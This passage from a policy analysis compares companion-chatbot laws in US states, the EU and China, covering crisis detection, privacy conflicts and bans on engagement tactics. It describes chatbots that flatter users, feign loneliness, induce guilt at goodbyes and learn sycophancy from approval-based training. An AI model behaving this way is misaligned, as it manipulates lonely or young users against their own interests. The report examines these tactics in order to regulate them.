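The first version of Oregon's bill would have required operators to interrupt a conversation immediately if it contained suicidal thoughts or intent. The enacted law does not include this duty, though some descriptions of it may still mention it. The chatbot must instead give the 988 referral and, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts, offer further help determined by clinical best practice. For users under 25, it may offer a youth peer-support line as an alternative. The change avoids requiring the hard stops that the Partnership on AI primer warned against, but it leaves open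 what further help means. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that operators cannot tell whether they must do more than supply resources.

Washington has the longest list of forbidden engagement techniques. With minors, operators must take reasonable measures against a chatbot that:

- prompts the user to return for emotional support or company;
- praises excessively to create attachment or prolong use;
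- imitates a romantic partner;
- acts distressed, lonely or abandoned, or induces guilt, when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- promotes isolation from family and friends or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encourages the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
- discourages breaks or suggests coming back often;
- asks for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

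Oregon's shorter list covers rewards or affirmations meant to maximise time spent, guilt or simulated distress when a minor wants to leave, and false claims about what the chatbot is or can do. A separate clause covers statements that would lead a minor to believe the chatbot is a person, such as claims to be sentient, simulated dependence on the user and simulated romantic interest.

None of these bans would help the man, because he is an adult. In Washington he would get a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and a hotline number if the operator's system recognised his hint. The chatbot could still tell him every night that it would be lonely without him. Legislators have reasons to start with children, because children have less experience of manipulation and restrictions on what adults may read or hear face stronger constitutional objections. But the manipulative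 goodbyes described earlier also delayed adults from leaving.

Which chatbots a law covers matters as much as what it requires. The California and Washington laws cover chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, and Gluck points out that this definition may include tutors and general assistants. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. An operator might avoid Oregon's law by removing the unprompted questions, but that could also remove useful ones, such as asking a user who has slept badly for a month how they are coping.

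New York acted before California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists the state's statute, S-3008C, among the first enacted laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, the law has required a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and a notice that the companion is not human, given at the start of a conversation and every three hours. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

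### Federal inquiry and legislation

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could include internal targets and test results that outsiders cannot see.

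The same autumn, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill that would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. It had not become law when Singer and Sheehan described it in February 2026. Its ban would go further than all three state laws, which let minors use companions under restrictions.

### The biometric limit in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for emotion recognition, but its definition leaves out most of what chatbots do. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data derived from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A face or a voice can supply such data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, inferring emotion from the way someone types uses biometric data, but inferring it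 from the content of the text does not.

If a user says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, a system that infers sadness from the tone falls under the emotion-recognition rules. A classifier that reads only a transcript produced by another program, as OpenAI's did in its study of voice conversations, probably falls outside them. A system that only detects whispering or shouting is also outside them, unless it uses this to infer an emotion. Speech models that process sound and words together are harder to categorize. They may respond to a sad voice without producing an emotion label, so a regulator would have to decide whether inferring emotion is one of their purposes.

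Three sets of rules follow from the Act:

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Biometric systems, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Any AI system, including text chatbots | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | People must know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and that an emotion recognition system is operating | 2 August 2026 |

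The EU AI Act bans employers from using voice tools to judge whether staff are angry, but the ban does not cover text chatbots that classify staff messages. The Act treats other emotion recognition systems as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for them. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

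The manipulation ban applies to text, but its conditions are hard to meet. It covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion chatbot that persuaded a user to stop seeing their family might meet these conditions, but one that kept a user chatting for an extra minute and a half rarely would. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, although serious depression might count as a disability. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

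The Act does not explicitly require systems to detect users in crisis. A text chatbot that failed to detect the man's hint would break none of the rules above. One that detected it and used it to keep him talking would break them only if its conduct met the conditions for manipulation.

### A duty to detect and the protection of intimate data

Emotional-state detectors process information that privacy law strictly protects. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information that reveals a person's mental health counts as health data, and the EU's highest court has held that sensitive information a company infers can count as well. An inference that a user is suicidal is therefore probably health data, even if the user only mentioned insurance. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal basis to process it. One exception covers emergencies that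 threaten someone's life, but only when the person is incapable of consenting. A company would have difficulty relying on that exception to scan the messages of everyone who is well.

Washington has a similar conflict between two of its own laws. Its My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers by machine learning, and requires consent to collect it unless the collection is needed for a service the user requested. The state's chatbot law now requires operators to make such inferences about suicidal thoughts. According to LexBlog, the right to sue under the chatbot law is modeled on the one in the health data act. An operator could argue that crisis detection doesn't need consent because it is part of any companion service the operator may legally offer. Asking for consent at sign-up would be safer, but anyone who refused could not use the chatbot, because the law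 requires detection.

China's Measures repeat the requirement that providers identify risks while protecting privacy, but do not specify how to do both. They prohibit giving conversation data to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise, yet they require providers to contact a user's relatives in an emergency. Telling relatives why they should call the user discloses part of a private conversation. OpenAI's Trusted Contact reduces this problem by obtaining consent in advance and keeping the message short. Chinese providers could also keep the message short, but naming a contact is weaker evidence of consent when users must do so to register.

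The conflict is easier to manage for suicide than for dependence. A classifier can check a message for explicit suicidal intent, trigger a banner and keep no record that identifies the user. California and Oregon require operators to publish or report how many referrals they made, and forbid personal information in those reports. To detect dependence, a provider needs a history of the user's evenings, moods and relationships, which it could also use to draw them back to the app. A law that requires providers to detect dependence should therefore let them use the result only to protect the user. China's Measures provide part of this protection by limiting data sharing and the use of data for training, but they do not expressly restrict the use of a dependence score to safety.

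In a Chinese journal article on regulating these services, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable and propose considering users' mental state. This would protect isolated adults whom age-based rules overlook. It would also bring back much of what the final text removed, because providers would have to assess every adult user to find the vulnerable ones.

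The opposite approach avoids the conflict by regulating what the chatbot says. A ban on telling users that the chatbot will be lonely without them doesn't require operators to estimate anyone's feelings, and if it covered every user, they wouldn't need to check ages either. Washington and Oregon limit their bans to minors, so operators have to find out who is a minor or treat everyone as one. Such bans cannot replace crisis detection, because the right reply to a suicidal user depends on recognising the danger.

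### Whether a list can reach learned behaviour

Several items in these lists depend on the designer's intent. Washington's law refers to praise and other outputs "designed to" foster attachment or promote isolation, and Oregon's refers to rewards given for the purpose of maximising time spent. But a chatbot can learn manipulative behaviour from approval ratings without anyone designing it, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, so a company that is sued could argue that it never intended its chatbot to flatter users.

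Other provisions do not require proof of intent. Washington bars chatbots from imitating a romantic partner for any reason, and both states bar guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye. Both states require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the behaviour. An operator that tests its chatbot, finds that it begs minors to stay and releases it anyway would struggle to show that its measures were reasonable, however the behaviour arose. The EU's manipulation ban covers effects as well as objectives, and according to its preamble a provider need not have intended the harm, but the techniques must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

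Training can also produce a tactic that nobody listed. The most effective goodbye tactic in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a hint that the user would miss something, involves no guilt, loneliness or distress, so it falls outside Oregon's rule on goodbyes and the matching item in Washington's list. Washington's law might still cover it, because the list only gives examples of a wider category, and one of them is discouraging breaks. But that category is limited to techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, and a teaser about a story may not do that. China's exit rule handles this case better because it prohibits obstructing a user's exit by continuing the interaction, whatever emotion the chatbot appeals to, although a regulator would have to decide whether "good night" is a request to leave.

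Broader wording also causes problems. Gluck warns that Washington's rule against discouraging breaks could cover a wide range of ordinary engagement, so companies may not know what is prohibited. Gluck also warns that Oregon's limits on what a chatbot says about the relationship may raise First Amendment concerns. Washington's law, unlike Oregon's, has a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one provision.

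A law could also address the cause by restricting what developers train for. China's rule against making user dependence a goal of a service comes closest. If a company rewarded its model for longer sessions, its records might show that it had this goal, and regulators already receive assessments that include how long people use the service. The rule would be less useful against a company that trained only on thumbs-up ratings and accidentally produced a sycophantic chatbot. The ban on excessive pandering matters more in that case, and regulators would have to test the chatbot's replies to enforce it.

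### Compliance so far

In the clearest response to any of these laws, companies in China have withdrawn AI companions. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported before the Measures took effect that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were removing user-created characters. Tencent also closed its companion service, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). One user, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years.

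The closures show that the rules changed what companies offer, but they are little evidence of whether detecting distress or letting users leave freely works. For a general assistant such as Doubao, dropping companions may cost less than building the safeguards. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to another of its apps, which is devoted to AI characters, and some people tried to rebuild their partners elsewhere by uploading old conversations. People who relied emotionally on a companion may therefore have moved to a different service or grieved alone, neither of which the rules were meant to achieve. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Xinhua, expects the Measures to shift companies from maximising engagement towards healthier designs, which may yet happen among the services that stayed.

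Fines are unlikely to be the main reason companies comply with China's rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan at about $30,000, which equals thirty violations at California's minimum of $1,000 each. The power to order a service to close is a far greater threat. In California and Oregon, the cost depends on how courts count violations. If they counted each user of a chatbot without a proper protocol as a separate violation, a million users could cost a company a billion dollars, but each user would first have to show an injury.

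Evidence from the United States will take longer. Oregon's and Washington's laws do not yet apply, and California's annual reports start in July 2027. Those reports will mainly give the number of crisis referrals, which is a poor measure of how well detection works. Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 express suicidal intent, and each company's detector catches 90% of those 1,500. If the first company's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users and the second's wrongly flags 1%, the first company would report about 2,350 referrals and the second about 11,300. The company with the worse detector would appear to have helped almost five times as many people.
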